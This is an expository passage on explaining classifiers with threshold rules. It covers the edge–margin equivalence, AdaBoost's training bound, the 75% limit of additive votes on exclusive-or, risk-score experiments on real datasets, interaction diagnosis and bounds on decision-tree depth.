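A condition that is both necessary and sufficient exists for any finite sample of cases. Write the classes as +1 and −1, so that *f*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) equals +1 when a rule *h* agrees with the model and −1 when it does not. Include the reverse of every rule, and also a rule that always predicts +1, which does the work of the vote's threshold. Scale the voting weights *w*ⱼ so that their absolute values add up to 1. The margin of the vote is then its narrowest win over all the cases:

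margin = min over cases *i* of *f*(*x*ᵢ) × Σ over *j* of *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ).

A positive margin means that the vote matches the model on every case in the sample.

We can also give the cases their own weights, which add up to 1. The edge of a rule is the total weight of the cases on which it agrees with the model, minus one half. A rule with an edge of 0.1 agrees with the model on 60% of the sample by weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2010) prove in *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability* that some vote has a positive margin if and only if, however we weight the cases, at least one rule has a positive edge. Kakade's *Boosting* states a quantitative version, in which every weighting gives some rule an edge of at least γ exactly when some vote has a margin of at least 2γ.

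For one direction, suppose a vote wins by at least 2γ on every case. Its average win is then at least 2γ under any weighting of the cases. This average equals the average of twice each rule's edge, weighted by the rules' voting weights. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some rule has an edge of at least γ.

The other direction follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games. *Weak Learnability = Linear Separability* (Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, 2008) illustrates it geometrically. Each case is plotted as a point whose coordinates are +1 for every rule that agrees with the model on it and −1 for every rule that disagrees. Each weighting of the cases gives a point in the region that these points span. If every weighting leaves some rule with a non-zero edge, the region does not contain the origin, so some plane through the origin has all the points on one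 side. The direction perpendicular to that plane gives the voting weights.

For example, suppose there are three cases and three rules, and each rule is wrong on just one case, a different one for each rule. An equal vote gets every case right by two to one, so its margin is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. However the cases are weighted, at least one has 1/3 or less of the total weight. The rule that is wrong only on that case is right on at least 2/3 of the weight, so its edge is at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, which is half the margin.

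A single pair of cases can violate the condition, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Singer's example of a dataset with two identical cases that have opposite labels. Every rule is right on one and wrong on the other, so if each case gets half the weight, every rule's edge is zero. Two inputs in the same cell cause the same problem if the model assigns them different classes. An exact match therefore requires both kinds of loss to be zero on the sample.

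A weaker condition is enough for an approximate match. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer consider only weightings that give no case more than 1/*k* of the total weight. If, under each of these weightings, some rule has a positive edge, then some vote agrees with the model on all but at most *k* cases. With 1,000 cases and *k* = 100, this guarantees a fidelity of at least 90% on the sample. When *k* equals the number of cases, only equal weights are allowed, and the best single rule meets the condition without a vote.

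### Finding the vote with AdaBoost

AdaBoost, an algorithm from the 1990s, builds a matching vote one rule at a time. People usually train it on true labels, but it can equally be trained on a model's outputs. Princeton University's *The training error theorem for boosting* gives the steps, which for a sample of *m* cases are:

1. Give every case the weight 1/*m*.
2. Find a rule with a low weighted disagreement ε with the model.
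3. Give that rule the voting weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each case on which the rule disagrees with the model by *e*^α and the weight of every other case by *e*^−α. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

After *T* rounds, the vote predicts class +1 if the sum of the chosen rules' answers, each multiplied by its α, is positive.

Suppose the first rule disagrees with the model on three of ten cases. Then ε = 0.3 and α = 0.42. After rescaling, those three cases weigh 1/6 each and the other seven weigh 1/14 each, so each group totals one half. The first rule and any copy of it now have an edge of zero, so the next rule must contribute something new. The voting weight α is half the logarithmic weight from the independent case, but AdaBoost avoids the problem with copies by measuring each rule's agreement after accounting for the rules already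 chosen.

The proof that this works has three steps. First, multiplying out all the updates shows that the final weight of a case is proportional to exp(−*f*(*x*)*S*(*x*)), where *S* is the total of the vote. Second, this exponential is at least 1 wherever the vote disagrees with the model. The share of such cases is therefore at most the average of the exponential over the sample, which equals the product of the rescaling factors from all the rounds. Third, a round in which the chosen rule has an edge of γ has a rescaling factor of √(1 − 4γ²), which is at most exp(−2γ²). If the edge is at least γ in every round,

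disagreement on the sample ≤ exp(−2γ²*T*).

With an edge of 0.1 in every round, this bound falls below 1% after 231 rounds. Reaching that level takes 37 rounds with an edge of 0.25 and 922 with an edge of 0.05. With an edge of 0.1, the bound falls below 1/1,000 after 346 rounds. On a sample of 1,000 cases, the vote must then match the model on every case, because a single disagreement would be a rate of 1/1,000.

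A list of 231 rules is a long explanation, but because the vote is a sum of step functions, a reader can study it as one graph per feature. Five features give five graphs, however many rules there are. The number of rounds is also only an upper limit, and the actual disagreement may fall much faster. The need for many rounds is not unique to AdaBoost, though. *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (Telgarsky, 2011) cites earlier work showing that the number of rounds must in general grow in proportion to ln(1/ε), where ε is now the disagreement one is willing to accept.

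The margin also determines how far one can simplify a vote after finding it. Suppose a vote has a margin of 0.2 on 1,000 cases, and we draw 346 of its rules at random, with repeats, in proportion to their weights, and give each draw an equal vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws strays from its expected value, the chance of getting a given case wrong is below 1 in 1,000. The expected number of errors is therefore below one, so at least one selection of 346 rules makes no errors. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of rules. AdaBoost doesn't always find the vote with the largest margin, but Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, proves that multiplying every α by a small constant during training brings it close.

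### The exclusive-or model

The exclusive-or model assigns class 1 when exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ exceeds 0.5, and class 0 otherwise. As in the sum model, the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square. The thresholds *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.5 divide the square into four quarters, and the model assigns a single class to each quarter, so these two rules together have no information loss.

At any value of *x*₁, the model assigns class 1 to exactly half of the possible values of *x*₂, so every rule about *x*₁ agrees with the model on 50% of inputs and has zero edge. The same is true of rules about *x*₂. If a sample contains one input from each quarter, using the same two values of each feature, AdaBoost stops in the first round with ε = ½ and α = 0. Telgarsky (2011) calls the largest set of cases that can be weighted so that every rule has zero edge the "hard core" of a sample. A vote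 can match the model on every case only if the hard core is empty, and here it is the whole sample.

No weighted vote of single-feature rules agrees with the exclusive-or model on more than 75% of inputs, however many thresholds it uses and whatever its weights. To prove this, we can write the vote as "class 1 if *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) > *c*". For each value of *x*₁, the vote assigns class 1 to the set of *x*₂ values where *g*₂(*x*₂) > *c* − *g*₁(*x*₁). A larger *g*₁(*x*₁) lowers this bound, so it can only add values to the set. Therefore, for any two values of *x*₁, one set contains the other.

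Let *u* be a value in the left half of the square, so that *u* + 0.5 is in the right half. Let *A* be the set of *x*₂ values that the vote puts in class 1 at *u*, and *B* the corresponding set at *u* + 0.5. The model puts the upper half of the *x*₂ values in class 1 at *u* and the lower half at *u* + 0.5.

Suppose *B* contains *A*. Then every *x*₂ in the upper half produces at least one error. If *x*₂ is in *A*, it is also in *B*, and the vote is wrong at *u* + 0.5. If it isn't in *A*, the vote is wrong at *u*. If instead *A* contains *B*, the same argument applies to the lower half. Either way, the errors on the two vertical lines cover a length of at least ½, which is a quarter of the lines' combined length of 2. The whole square can be divided into such pairs of lines, so the vote disagrees with the model on at least 25% of inputs.

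The proof requires only that the score is a sum, so it also applies to smooth curves. A vote that predicts class 1 when either feature exceeds 0.5 reaches the limit, because it is wrong only where both features exceed 0.5. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Voting classifiers, training error of boosting* has a worked example of this pattern, in which three of the four quarters get one class and the fourth gets the other. A left-right rule has a weight of 1/7, and a top-bottom rule and a constant rule have 3/7 each. The totals in the four quarters are 1, 5/7, 1/7 and −1/7, and no weights could give every pair of adjacent quarters opposite signs.

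With the two thresholds at 0.5, the combination loss is 25%. Predicting class 1 whenever the two rules give different answers would remove that loss, but that instruction is not a weighted vote.

A vote can appear to overcome this limit on a finite sample. In a random sample of 1,000 inputs, the values of *x*₁ are probably all different. A vote can then match the model on every case by placing a threshold between neighboring values wherever the model's class changes, which takes about 500 thresholds on *x*₁ alone. On new inputs, this vote agrees with the model 50% of the time, like any rule about *x*₁. Its margin of only about 0.002 is a warning sign. Passing the edge condition on a sample therefore doesn't guarantee fidelity on new inputs.

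Many interactions reduce a vote's agreement with the model much less than this one. For example, a model might predict high risk for people who are old and have high blood pressure, and also for people who smoke and have diabetes. No feature reverses its effect, but no vote matches the model exactly. Two high-risk patients, one with only old age and high blood pressure and one with only smoking and diabetes, have each risk factor once between them. So do two low-risk patients, one with only old age and smoking and one with only high blood pressure and diabetes. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the vote must get at least one of the four patients wrong. If the 16 combinations of risk factors are equally common, a vote can still agree with the model on 15 of them, or 94%. This vote gives smoking and diabetes 2 points each, gives age and blood pressure 1 point each, and predicts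 high risk from 4 points upward.

### Linear models with a margin

A weighted vote of single-feature rules can approximate a linear model because the model adds its features, but the number of rules needed depends on how many cases lie close to the model's boundary. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies data in which every feature lies between −1 and 1 and a linear score *w*·*x* separates the classes. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1, and the score is at least γ for every positive case and at most −γ for every negative one. The margin γ is measured on the original features, not on the rules' answers. The paper proves that, under any weighting of the cases, some threshold rule on a single feature has an edge of at least γ/2, up to an arbitrarily small shortfall.

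We can see why by choosing a rule at random. Reverse the features with negative weights, so that all the weights are positive. Pick feature *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, then pick a threshold evenly between −1 and 1, and predict the positive class if the feature is above the threshold. For a feature value of *x*ᵢ, that happens with probability (1 + *x*ᵢ)/2. Averaging over the features gives

P(random rule predicts positive) = ½ + ½ *w*·*x*.

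This is at least ½ + γ/2 for a positive case and at most ½ − γ/2 for a negative one. The random rule is therefore right with probability at least ½ + γ/2 on every case, and so on average under any weighting of the cases. At least one actual rule must do as well as that average. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove the result by counting links in a graph that connects each rule to the cases it classifies correctly.

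The useful rule may not test the feature with the largest weight in the linear model. A feature can have a weight of zero and still predict every case perfectly if other features contain the same information. Someone who uses the weights to rank features could therefore miss the best single rule.

Since some rule always has an edge, boosting must succeed. Moshkovitz and colleagues use an older algorithm than AdaBoost, called boost-by-majority, which counts every chosen rule equally. The result is a risk score, a list of conditions with small whole-number weights, like the points table for defendants. It reaches an accuracy of 1 − ε with a number of conditions of order

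γ⁻² × ln(1/ε),

which doesn't depend on the number of features.

AdaBoost's guarantee requires a very long vote when the margin is narrow. In the sum model, inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the diagonal, so the margin over the whole square is zero. If we discard the 5% of inputs closest to the diagonal, the margin is about 0.025, and the guarantee requires about 14,400 rounds to bring disagreement on the rest below 1%. But 49 well-placed thresholds agree with the sum model on 99% of all inputs. The guarantee allows for the least favorable weighting and any number of features, so it is a poor guide to the length of the shortest vote for a particular model.

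### Short scores on real data

Moshkovitz and colleagues also tested how close 13 real datasets come to satisfying their assumption. They removed the cases that prevented a linear score from separating the true classes, then measured the margin on the rest. They had to remove at most 10% of the cases in seven datasets, and 35% in the worst one, which covers criminal reoffending. The margin was often tiny. It was above 0.1 in only four datasets, and it was 0.000002 in *spambase*, a collection of emails. At that margin, the guarantee would allow hundreds of billions of conditions.

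The risk scores in the experiments had between 2 and 12 conditions on average. For seven of the datasets, the table compares their accuracy with the best accuracy among three other methods: ordinary decision trees, trees trained to resist small changes in the input, and another algorithm for risk scores.

| Dataset | Cases kept for linear separation | Margin | Conditions in the risk score | Accuracy of the risk score | Best accuracy of the other methods |
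|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 90% | 0.33 | 8.0 | 90% | 90% |
| adult | 84% | 0.001 | 6.0 | 81% | 83% |
| breastcancer | 97% | 0.0003 | 11.0 | 96% | 96% |
| heart | 89% | 0.0003 | 9.5 | 82% | 82% |
| careval | 96% | 0.003 | 8.7 | 77% | 97% |
| spambase | 94% | 0.000002 | 5.6 | 79% | 92% |
| diabetes | 77% | 0.0008 | 2.1 | 65% | 76% |

The risk score was at most three percentage points less accurate than the best alternative on nine of the 13 datasets, and it was also the shortest model on nine. On *adult*, a set of census records, a score with six conditions came within two percentage points of the accuracy of a decision tree with 414 internal nodes. On some other datasets, the score did little or no better than always predicting the most common class. That class makes up 89% of the cases in *bank*, where the score was only slightly more accurate, and 65% in *diabetes*, where it was no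 more accurate.

The margin predicts these results poorly. The scores did well on *heart* and *breastcancer* despite tiny margins, and badly on *careval*, a set of car evaluations, where the margin is ten times larger. Much of the loss on *careval* came from how the algorithm chose its conditions and weights, since the other risk-score algorithm did far better with a vote of similar length, reaching 91% with about ten terms.

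Jung and colleagues tried a simpler method on 22 public datasets. It selects a few features, fits a logistic regression (a linear model for probabilities), then rescales the coefficients and rounds them to whole numbers. With at most five features and weights from −3 to 3, the scores had an average AUC of 87%. Random forests, a kind of tree ensemble, reached 92% using all the features (38 on average). Rounding lowered the AUC by less than one percentage point. A slower method, which searches for the most accurate whole-number weights for up to six hours per model, had the same average accuracy as the rounded scores, 86%. All the datasets involved tasks that a person could plausibly learn from the given features, so the results don't extend to images, for example.

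To explain why simplifying costs so little, Jung and colleagues treat the short score as the full score plus random noise. If the full score is normally distributed with equal variance in each class, and *r* is the variance of the noise divided by that variance, then

AUC of the short score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full score) / √(1 + *r*)).

A fall from 92% to 87% corresponds to *r* = 0.56, so the noise can have more than half the variance of the score and cause a drop of only five percentage points.

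This result concerns accuracy, not fidelity, because Jung and colleagues compared the scores with true outcomes, not with the random forests' predictions. Under the same assumptions, the full and short scores differ more in their predictions than in their accuracy. With a threshold midway between the class means, the full score is right on 84% of cases and the short one on 79%, but they disagree on about 14%. The study of defendants has the same limitation. The two-feature points table and a random forest with 64 features led to nearly identical estimated rates of release and of failure to appear, but two policies can have the same rates and release different people.

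## When is a non-linear combination needed, and does it still explain?

A non-linear combination takes the rules' yes-or-no outputs as its inputs and can give each cell whatever class fits best. For the exclusive-or model, a small decision tree can predict class 1 when exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ exceeds 0.5. The tree uses the same two rules as the weighted vote that reached 75%, but it matches the model's prediction on every input.

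Choosing each cell's label freely removes combination loss but does not reduce information loss, because inputs in the same cell still get the same class. Measuring which loss is larger therefore helps in deciding whether to replace a vote with something more complicated.

### Diagnosing the larger loss

The measurement needs only the rules and access to the model:

1. Draw inputs from the distribution of interest, and record each rule's answers and the model's class.
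2. On one part of this sample, fit a weighted vote to the answers.
3. On the same part, fit an unrestricted classifier to the same answers, such as a random forest or a table that gives each cell its most common class.
4. Compare the fidelity of the two on the rest of the sample.

If the vote and the unrestricted classifier have low and nearly equal fidelity, information loss dominates, and the summary needs more rules or better thresholds. If the vote's fidelity is well below the unrestricted classifier's, combination loss is substantial. The table's held-out fidelity is a good estimate of the cell limit when there are few cells. But when there are many, most held-out cases fall in cells that had few cases in the first part of the sample, so any fitted classifier tends to fall short of the limit, and the gap between the two fidelities understates the combination loss.

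Both losses can occur together. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the unit square and a model assigns class 1 when exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ exceeds 0.6, but the rules use thresholds of 0.5.

| Thresholds of the two rules | Cell limit | Best weighted vote | Information loss | Combination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 84% | 0% | 16% |

Moving the thresholds to 0.6 lets a plain vote reach 84%, more than any non-linear classifier can reach with the old rules. The change also increases the combination loss from 9% to 16%, so one should repeat the diagnosis after changing the rules.

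The choice of unrestricted classifier matters too. Most programs for growing decision trees are greedy, meaning they choose each test for its immediate improvement. In the exclusive-or model, neither rule alone improves on guessing, so a program that stops when no test helps will never add the second level of tests. Both fidelities would then be low, and we would wrongly blame the rules.

In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues similarly detect interactions by comparing an unrestricted prediction model with one that cannot represent a particular interaction. If the restricted model predicts worse, the interaction matters. Applying this test to one pair of features at a time can show which pairs contribute to a vote's combination loss.

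The experiments by Moshkovitz and colleagues allow a rough version of the diagnosis on real data, with true labels in place of a model's outputs. In six of their datasets, every feature has only two values, so a tree and a weighted vote work with the same cells. For each dataset, they estimated the smallest share of cases that must be removed so that no two near-identical cases have different labels. With two-valued features, the share that remains is the cell limit on the sample. The share that remains after removing the fewest cases needed to make the classes linearly separable is roughly the share that the best weighted vote gets right.

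| Dataset | Features | Cell limit, whole sample | Weighted vote, whole sample | Better risk score, test cases | Decision tree, test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 36 | 88% | 84% | 82% | 83% |
| bank | 57 | 97% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| careval | 15 | 100% | 96% | 91% | 97% |
| compasbin | 12 | 68% | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| ficobin | 17 | 79% | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| mushroom | 113 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

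On *compasbin*, which covers criminal reoffending, almost all the error is information loss, because people with identical recorded features have different outcomes. On *bank*, the cell limit is seven points above the vote on the whole sample, but the tree and the risk score tie on test cases, so much of the apparent combination loss probably comes from cells with only one or two cases.

The tree clearly beats the risk scores on only one of the six datasets, *Careval*, where it leads by six points. But a weighted vote of all the features gets about 96% of that sample right, so most of the gap seems to come from how short the scores are or how well they were fitted. So these datasets give little reason to expect a large combination loss for true labels. A trained model might still contain interactions that its labels don't require.

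### Measuring interactions by decomposing the model

Another way to look for interactions is to split the model's output into parts that depend on one feature, on two features, and so on. The statistician Giles Hooker proposed such a functional decomposition for learned models in 2004. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning software package, gives it as

*f*(*x*) = *g*₀ + Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *g*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + …

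The constant *g*₀ is the model's average output. Every other term is the output averaged over all remaining features, with the term's own features held fixed, minus the terms that involve fewer of those features. A term for two features thus contains only the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain. If the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes Hooker's screening method as a search for the smallest set of terms that accounts for a chosen share of the total variance.

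In the exclusive-or model, the average output is ½ at every value of *x*₁ and at every value of *x*₂, so both single-feature terms are zero and the pair term accounts for all the variance.

In the sum model, the model assigns class 1 with probability *x*₁ at a given *x*₁, so the term for *x*₁ is *x*₁ − ½, which has variance 1/12. The term for *x*₂ has the same variance. The output has variance 1/4, so the pair term accounts for the remaining 1/12, a third of the total. Yet a weighted vote of threshold rules has no combination loss for this model. The interaction appears only because the model turns its score into a class. If we decompose the score *x*₁ + *x*₂ instead, the pair term is zero.

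A large interaction term does not prove that a vote will fail, because a transformation of the score may remove the interaction. For example, taking logarithms turns the ratio of weight to squared height into a sum of one term for weight and one for height. Comparing fitted classifiers is more direct, because it measures the loss in the units that matter for a rule summary. Decomposition is more useful for identifying which features interact.

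Correlated features complicate the decomposition because averaging over the other features as if they were independent includes combinations that never occur. Hooker's generalized version (2007) weights inputs by the joint distribution of the features, which again gives a unique result, according to *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023). But *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) points out that this requires estimating the joint distribution, which is difficult with many features. The same paper also argues against decompositions that force the single-feature terms to be uncorrelated. If a model simply adds two correlated features, such a decomposition cannot return those features as its terms.

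Single-feature terms are also ambiguous as explanations when features interact. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compares four methods that describe a model as a sum of single-feature effects. The methods treat the non-additive part of the model differently, so they can give different curves for the same feature of the same model.

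One can instead keep the sum and add a few terms for pairs of features. In the example with four risk factors, a vote of single-feature rules matches at most 15 of the 16 combinations. A score that gives one point for old age together with high blood pressure, and one for smoking together with diabetes, matches all 16 if it predicts high risk at one point or more. This score is also easier to read than the vote.

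The right pairs are hard to find. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so fitting every term at once is impractical. *Meta-ANOVA* (2024) uses the trained model to screen out unnecessary interactions before fitting the rest.

### How deep must a tree be?

A decision tree over the rules can represent interactions among any number of features, but it may have to be deep. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies how deep the tree must be to keep its disagreement with the classifier within ε. The trees may use any rules from a given set, and the guarantees must hold for every distribution of inputs.

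The main result applies to rule sets with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two classes in every possible way. Threshold rules on a fixed number of features satisfy this condition. For any model and any such rule set, exactly one of three things is true:

- **The rules cannot approximate the model.** Under some distribution, every tree disagrees with the model by more than a fixed amount. This happens if the model depends on *x*₂ and all the rules test *x*₁.
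- **The rules can approximate the model, but without a common bound on depth.** Some finite tree reaches any desired ε under any distribution, but no function of ε limits the depth for all distributions.
- **A constant depth is enough.** The same maximum depth works for every distribution and every ε above zero.

Bressan and colleagues call a model "interpretable" by a set of rules only if some function of ε limits the depth. For rule sets with a finite VC dimension, the theorem excludes intermediate cases, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as ε shrinks. For richer rule sets, a depth proportional to ln(1/ε) is enough whenever any such function exists, but it is an open question whether a constant depth would also be enough.

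The second case differs from the third in having a guaranteed margin above 50% agreement. For any fixed γ between 0 and ½, however small, the depth is bounded if there is some *d* such that every distribution has a tree of depth at most *d* that agrees with the model on at least a share ½ + γ of inputs. So if trees of some fixed depth can reach 51% agreement on every distribution, trees of some larger fixed depth can reach 99.9% on every distribution.

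The proof extends the argument for weighted votes. By the minimax theorem, the edge guarantee implies that one can draw depth-*d* trees at random so that, on each input in a finite sample, the drawn tree is right with probability at least ½ + γ. A majority vote of *r* such trees is then right on the whole sample, where *r* doesn't depend on the distribution or on ε. One can turn the vote into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The final tree has depth at most *r* × *d*, and if the sample is large enough, the tree is also accurate on the distribution.

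If no such guarantee exists, then for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth do little better than guessing. Bressan and colleagues mix these distributions with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. As ε shrinks, a tree must do well on harder and harder parts of the mixture, and they can choose the parts to make the required depth grow faster than any proposed function of ε.

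A second theorem gives an explicit bound that doesn't require a finite VC dimension. Under the same edge guarantee,

depth ≤ *d*/(2γ²) × ln(1/(2ε)).

The tree grows in phases, and each phase replaces every leaf with a tree of depth at most *d*. If the model assigns class 1 to a share *q* of the inputs at a leaf, the leaf's impurity is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is at least the error of predicting the leaf's most common class. Suitably chosen trees multiply the average impurity by at most 1 − 2γ² in each phase. The impurity starts at ½ or less, so after *m* phases the tree disagrees with the model on at most a share ½ exp(−2γ²*m*) of inputs, which gives the bound.

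This guarantee can hold where AdaBoost's condition fails. In the exclusive-or model, single rules can have zero edge, so *d* = 1 doesn't work, but *d* = 2 does because trees of depth two match the model exactly under every distribution.

A tree of bounded depth can still be far too large to read. With *d* = 1, an edge of 0.1 and a disagreement of 1%, the bound is 196 levels. A tree that deep can have about 10⁵⁹ leaves, whereas AdaBoost's guarantee gives 231 rules.

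Bressan and colleagues prove that suitable trees exist, but do not address how to find them or how many cases that would take. The tree can also change with the distribution and with ε, so even when the depth is constant, a single tree may not work for every distribution and every ε.

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, cite a 1976 result that finding the best tree is NP-complete. They study trees that may pass some cases to a black box, and compare exact search with two methods based on greedy growth. Over 15 real datasets, the error rates of the three methods were within 0.6 percentage points of one another on average. The gap reached 10.9 points on some small datasets, but no method was consistently better. Greedy growth therefore often works in practice, although it fails on patterns such as exclusive-or.

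### Boxes and tilted boundaries

Bressan and colleagues' result for threshold rules on single features separates models with box-shaped regions from models with tilted boundaries. Suppose the inputs in class 1 form *k* boxes in a space of *d* features. Each box has at most 2*d* sides, so a tree that tests every side has at most 2*dk* levels and matches the model exactly under any distribution. This holds for the exclusive-or model and for every tree ensemble, although an ensemble may have billions of boxes.

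A model with a tilted boundary, such as the sum model, falls in the second case. Under any single distribution, enough small boxes will approximate it as closely as one likes. To see why no depth works for all distributions, consider a construction by Moshkovitz and colleagues. They place groups of four cases at regular intervals along a tilted line, with two cases just above the line and two just below. A threshold on either feature cuts this sequence at one point and splits at most one group. Each leaf of a tree therefore receives a run of whole groups, half in each class, plus a few stray cases at the ends. With *n* cases and *s* leaves, the tree is right on at most a share

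½ + 4*s*/*n*

of the cases. A tree with 64 leaves gets at most 51% of 25,600 such cases right, even though a straight line separates them perfectly.

Rescaling the features places the same construction along the diagonal of the sum model. The result is very different when inputs are spread evenly over the square. A tree can use all but its last level to find which of several equal-width columns contains *x*₁, then test *x*₂ against the diagonal's height at the middle of that column. With *D* levels, this tree disagrees with the model on 1/2^(*D*+1) of inputs. With six levels, it has 64 leaves and a fidelity of 99.2%.

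That tree contains 63 thresholds, and a vote of 63 threshold rules can reach the same fidelity. But each of the tree's predictions depends on only six tests, so a reader who wants to understand a single decision may prefer the tree. The vote may be better for seeing the overall effect of each feature.

### Separated classes and parity

Models that leave a gap between their classes are easier to approximate than models with inputs right at the boundary. Moshkovitz and colleagues call data *r*-separated if any two cases from different classes differ by at least 2*r* on some feature. They prove that if such data has *d* features, all between −1 and 1, some tree of depth at most 6*d*/*r* classifies every case in the sample correctly, whatever the shape of the boundary.

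The tree uses thresholds placed on every feature at regular intervals smaller than 2*r*. Any two cases from different classes then have a threshold between them on at least one feature, so no cell contains both classes and no information is lost on the sample. The tree separates the classes by testing all the thresholds one after another, so its depth is the number of thresholds.

This bound is often much larger than necessary. For the nine-feature *breastcancer* dataset, the separation gives a bound of about 490 levels, but an ordinary decision tree with about 15 tests classified 94% of the test cases correctly.

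Part of the excess is avoidable. Because the thresholds on a feature are in order, a tree can find the right interval by repeated halving instead of testing each threshold in turn. With ten features and *r* = 0.1, 13 thresholds per feature are enough, and halving locates a value among the 14 intervals in four tests. The ten features then take 40 levels, compared with 600 in the bound. The number of cells is still 14¹⁰, or about 290 billion.

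Separation alone cannot prevent this exponential growth. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove it with the parity function, which extends exclusive-or to *d* features. Each feature is −1 or 1, and the class depends on whether the number of features equal to 1 is odd or even. The data contain every combination once, and the classes are as far apart as the range of the features allows. Any tree that is right on a share ½ + γ of the cases must have a size of at least

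γ × 2^*d*.

With 20 features, a tree needs more than 10,000 nodes to be right 51% of the time. A leaf does better than chance only if it contains a single case, because if any feature is untested, half of the cases at the leaf are odd and half are even. The functional decomposition fails in a similar way. Every term with fewer than *d* features is zero, so a search for important pairs or triples finds nothing.

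Yet parity has a very short description as whether the number of features equal to 1 is odd. This is also a non-linear combination of the same 20 rules, so the tree is huge only because the combination was restricted to trees. Depth is thus only one way to measure the complexity of an explanation. Bressan and colleagues extend their three cases to other measures, including the size of a logical circuit, which for parity grows only in proportion to the number of features.

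### Simpler explanations and matching scores

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity, a measure that doesn't depend on trees. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model by this measure must differ from the model on some inputs, because two functions with the same output on every input are the same function and so have the same shortest program.

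This obstacle is weaker than it may seem. The description and the model may differ only on inputs so rare that fidelity is almost perfect. Also, the relevant complexity is that of the function the model computes, not the size of the model's file. For example, a network with a million weights may compute parity, which one sentence can describe exactly.

Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies the reverse problem of approximating a tree with a neural network that has one hidden layer. Kumar measures complexity by Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total weight such a network, of any width, needs to represent a function. Kumar proves that a tree has infinite complexity because its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the sides of its boxes. With more than one feature, replacing each jump with a steep ramp or an S-shaped curve generally leaves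 the complexity infinite. Blurring the function in every direction makes the complexity finite, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features.

Matching only the tree's classes is much easier. Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that is at least 1 inside a box and below 1 outside it, so a threshold at 1 recovers the box exactly. Many very different scores produce the same classes, so a rule summary can match a model's classes perfectly and still misrepresent how close a case is to the boundary.

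### Does an opaque combination only move the opacity?

One objection to non-linear combinations is that readable rules don't help if nobody can understand the classifier that combines them. Twenty rules can produce more than a million sets of answers, and a neural network can assign any class to each set, so someone who knows all 20 rules still couldn't predict the output.

The same problem arises in concept bottleneck models. The first stage translates raw data, such as a photograph, into concepts that people understand, and the second stage predicts the class from those concepts. Schwartz and colleagues observe that researchers commonly use a small neural network for the second stage, even though that stage is supposed to be interpretable.

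The objection matters when someone offers the combination as the explanation. It doesn't affect the diagnosis of the two losses, which uses the unrestricted classifier only for measurement. The usual reply is that some non-linear combinations are simple, such as a shallow tree or a vote with a few pair terms. The exclusive-or tree has four leaves, and the score with two pairs of risk factors has two terms.

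In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) give a formal version of the objection. They count a model as interpretable if a computer can efficiently answer certain questions about its predictions, such as whether the values of three given features guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. A computer can answer this quickly for a single decision tree. For a weighted or majority vote of many trees, the problem is coNP-complete, even if every tree is below some fixed size. This means no known method is fast on every instance. They conclude that the difficulty comes from aggregating the trees, not from the size of each tree.

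Their results also show that the question remains tractable if the number of trees is small and fixed, so a few deep trees are better in this respect than many shallow ones. By contrast, the question is easy to answer for a single linear model but becomes intractable when only two are combined.

The score of a single weighted vote of single-feature rules is a sum, so it is easy to check whether some features guarantee a prediction. We set each of the other features to its least favorable value and add up the points. In the points table for defendants, a 20-year-old with one earlier failure to appear scores 14, above the threshold of 10.5. Age alone guarantees only 8 points and the earlier failure only 6, so the prediction depends on both.

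Some questions about a prediction are harder to answer for a tree than for a vote. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction is fast for a linear model with yes-or-no inputs, but NP-complete for a single decision tree. These results cover the worst case as models grow, so they don't imply that a person would struggle with three small trees.

Schwartz and colleagues instead explain only the cases that simple rules can handle. Each leaf of their trees either predicts a class or defers to a black box. During training, each deferred case adds a fixed penalty λ, so a leaf defers if the black box's errors plus the penalties total less than the leaf's own errors. The tree itself determines which cases to defer, so that decision is readable too.

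This approach was tested on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. An eight-level tree over yes-or-no concepts, combined with a black box that predicts directly from the photograph, matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model whose second stage has about 60,000 parameters. The tree fully determined the prediction for 57% of the cases. The other 43% went to the black box, so for those cases the concepts explain only why the tree deferred.

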